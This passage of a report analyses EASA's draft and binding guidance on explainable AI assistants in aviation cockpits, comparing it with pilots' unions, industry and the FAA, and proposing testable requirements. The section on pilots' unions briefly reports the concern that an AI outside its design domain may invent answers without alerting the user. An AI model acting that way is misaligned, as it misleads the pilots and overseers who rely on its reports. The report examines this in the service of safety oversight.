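EASA says little directly about workload, the best reason for an assistant to stay silent. Issue 02 lists "workload management" among the human factors themes but has no section on it. Under HF-25, the system should adapt its communication channel to the user's state, including workload and fatigue. EASA suggests that at first the system should propose such a change and let the user override it, but during an emergency that proposal would give the pilot another message to answer.

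### What is binding

EASA is turning this guidance into rules because of the EU's AI Act, which came into force on 1 August 2024. The Act requires transparency and human oversight for high-risk AI systems, and its Article 108 connects those requirements to EU aviation law.

| Document | Date | Status | What it adds for explanations and alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CS 25.1302 and CS 25.1322 | In use before the AI guidance | Apply when EASA certifies a large aeroplane | Usable cockpits and ranked alerts, whether or not the equipment uses AI |
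| Concept Paper, Issue 02 | March 2024 | Guidance | The EXP and HF objectives |
| NPA 2025-07 | 10 November 2025 | Proposal | General specifications for Levels 1 and 2 |
| Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 03 | 3 June 2026 | Draft | Level 3 and more kinds of AI |
| Second rule proposal | Planned for 2026 | Still to come in September 2026 | Requirements for particular areas of aviation |

Issue 02 can still affect a project because EASA can refer to it in a Certification Review Item, a document that records how EASA will treat an unusual feature of a particular design. A manufacturer that ignored the guidance would take a commercial risk. The objectives may have little influence on tablet apps, which do not need the same approval.

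An NPA, or notice of proposed amendment, is the draft on which EASA consults before changing its rules. EASA describes NPA 2025-07 as a set of "detailed specifications" on trustworthy AI that should maintain the current level of safety. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) quotes EASA as aiming for systems that are "both technically reliable and operationally understandable". Comments closed in March 2026, and AVweb reported on 10 September that EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation. Until it does, a manufacturer cannot know exactly which requirements a diversion assistant will have to meet.

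EASA had treated overreliance partly as a question of ethics. The proposal moves it to human factors, according to *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a set of slides by Waller, EASA's representative in Southeast Asia. Overreliance fits better there, because it is easier to treat as something a designer can measure in a simulator, like reading errors or missed alerts.

Proposed Issue 03 extends the guidance to systems that learn by trial and error and to those that reason from stored knowledge. EASA (2026) set a comment deadline of 12 August in its announcement and emphasised these techniques and Level 3 rather than changes to explanation depth or turn-taking. EASA (2026) also described a new Level 0 in a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific regulators. Level 0 covers AI that processes information in the background and has no direct contact with a user or link to a decision.

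*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an anonymous summary of the opening chapters of EASA's draft, reports that EASA keeps operational explainability but moves it from "human factors for AI" to "human-centred design". The draft also covers large language models, but strictly limits how critical their tasks can be. This matters for talking assistants because a language model can produce an explanation that sounds right but has little to do with how the software reached its result.

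The same summary describes "remote oversight" for Level 3, in which a person steps in only when the system raises an alert. Silence would then matter far more than at Level 1, where the pilot still has the instruments and the view outside. A remote supervisor who waits for alerts may have no reason to look until one arrives, so a failure that the system does not detect could go unnoticed.

EASA's current position on how much to explain, also summarized in its conference paper, is that explanations should be "fit for the safety and operational context" and that putting a person "in the loop" is not enough by itself. The agency suggests that regulators ask whether the human role is realistic in abnormal operations and how a manufacturer will detect declining performance after a system enters service. These are good questions to ask the maker of any diversion assistant, since its user is likely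 to be busy when the advice matters most.

### Pilots' unions, industry and the FAA

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots' unions, wants people to remain the "sole decision-making authority". In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, it warns against rules that could give AI even limited operational authority in safety-critical work. It considers "black box" systems unsuitable for such work and is concerned that an AI outside its design domain may stop answering or invent an answer without alerting the user.

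The unions' concern about invented answers is well founded, and EXP-19 is meant to address part of it. Their position on authority would in effect limit cockpit AI to Level 1. That would rule out the automatic actions that made extra work for the Cranfield pilots, but it would also rule out a system that takes over when a lone pilot loses consciousness. Pilots' unions also have an interest in keeping two people in the cockpit, although EASA reached a similar conclusion about current single-pilot concepts on safety grounds.

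The industry sources in Halldale's article were less critical. The regulatory team at CAE, a training and simulation company, described the proposal as technology-independent and focused on the degree of automation, human oversight and risk. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, advised training organisations to concentrate on Level 1 for now. He said EASA does not expect to approve Level 2 or 3A systems before 2035. If that forecast is right, HF-07 and HF-14 will not be tested in an approved product for years, although Level 1 assistants are already starting to speak.

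EASA told Halldale that certified systems will not be allowed to keep learning in service. Manufacturers can retrain them on the ground and release each update through a controlled process. This also helps pilots, because what they learn about an assistant's strengths and weaknesses would be less useful if it changed a little on every flight. Operators would monitor the systems' performance for deviations.

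The US approach is less detailed. The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance has no equivalent of EASA's numbered objectives on explanation depth or taking turns in conversation. It favours introducing AI step by step within existing safety requirements, distinguishes systems that have finished learning from those that continue to learn, and advises against describing AI as if it were a person.

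The US version of paragraph 25.1302 requires cockpit information "at a resolution and precision appropriate to the task", which is close to EXP-13, and paragraph 25.1322 covers alerts. These rules are binding for new large aeroplanes, while EASA's longer list is not. The FAA's approach leaves more room for new designs, but it gives the maker of a talking assistant little indication of what the regulator will accept. EASA's objectives are more useful to a designer now, despite the gaps.

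The two agencies also describe the relationship between people and AI differently. EASA uses the term "human-AI teaming", though it tries to avoid personifying the software by saying it has a "situation representation" rather than situation awareness. The wording could affect what pilots expect. Under HF-15, EASA warns that human-like speech can make people too optimistic about what a system can do, so a system that speaks should also make its limits known.

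### Turning aims into tests

The terms "relevant", "timely" and "when needed" are hard to test without numbers. HAIKU, the EU research project behind the COMBI route planner, developed assistants for several aviation jobs and tried them with licensed pilots and controllers. Human factors specialists used such cases to work out detailed requirements in eight areas, from human-centred design to organisational readiness. A team can scale these requirements to the stage its design has reached.

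The table shows how a designer might do this for three of the aims that matter most for a diversion assistant. The requirements and figures are invented.

| Aim | Requirement a designer could test | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable explanation depth | The first line has at most 12 words and includes the age of the oldest data. One tap opens a comparison with the second choice. | Stop the simulator after the crew chooses and ask why the assistant preferred that airport |
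| Clear signs of degraded performance | Within five seconds of losing weather data, the assistant marks every recommendation that depends on them. | Cut off the data in half the sessions and count the crews who notice before choosing |
| Few annoying alerts | Crews judge fewer than one unsolicited message per 100 flights to be useless. | Collect crews' ratings on ordinary flights |

The requirement on annoying alerts is the hardest to show compliance with. If a useless message occurred on 1% of flights, the chance of seeing none in 300 flights would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. An airline would therefore need about 300 consecutive flights without one to be 95% confident that the true rate was below 1%. If one useless message occurred, it would need about 470 flights. A simulator study is unlikely to include that many uneventful flights, so the evidence would have to come from service. Crews would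 also have to rate the messages, a small extra task, and the airline would need to make sure they kept doing so.

Depth is also difficult to specify, because "more detail" can mean several things. One way to organise these meanings is construal level theory, developed by the psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman. According to the theory, people tend to think about distant events in terms of their purpose and about near ones in terms of concrete details. Distance can refer to time, space, how close other people seem, or how likely an event is.

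Researchers have proposed using the theory to design layers of explanation for operational work. For example, an assistant in a control tower with one runway might suggest letting a departure go before the next arrival. The arrival is four nautical miles away at 140 knots, so it will reach the runway in about 103 seconds. The departure needs 80 seconds to line up and take off. The table gives three layers for the tower and for the diversion to Toulouse.

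| Layer | Control tower | Diversion |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | "Departure first, to reduce delay" | "Toulouse, for a safer stop" |
| Deciding fact | "103 seconds available, 80 needed" | "900 metres to spare, 200 at Bordeaux" |
| Full basis | Positions, speeds, wind, aircraft types and the assumed time to line up | Weather reports, landing weight, assumed braking and failed systems |

A controller planning the next half hour may need only the purpose. When the arrival is four miles away, the deciding fact is more useful, because the controller then knows that the plan has a 23-second margin if the departing crew is slow to line up.

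The theory suggests more concrete explanations as an event approaches, and EASA's EXP-13 calls for shorter ones as time runs out. These are compatible because an explanation can be both concrete and short. A controller can check "103 seconds available, 80 needed" but not "departure first, to reduce delay", though both are five words long. EASA obscures this difference by using "level of abstraction" to mean the amount of detail. A designer who shortens an explanation by removing the numbers may leave only the part that a busy person can't check.

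Most of the evidence for construal level theory comes from experiments in which people described or judged everyday events, so designers would still have to test whether the message "103 seconds available, 80 needed" helps a controller who can see both aircraft from the window.
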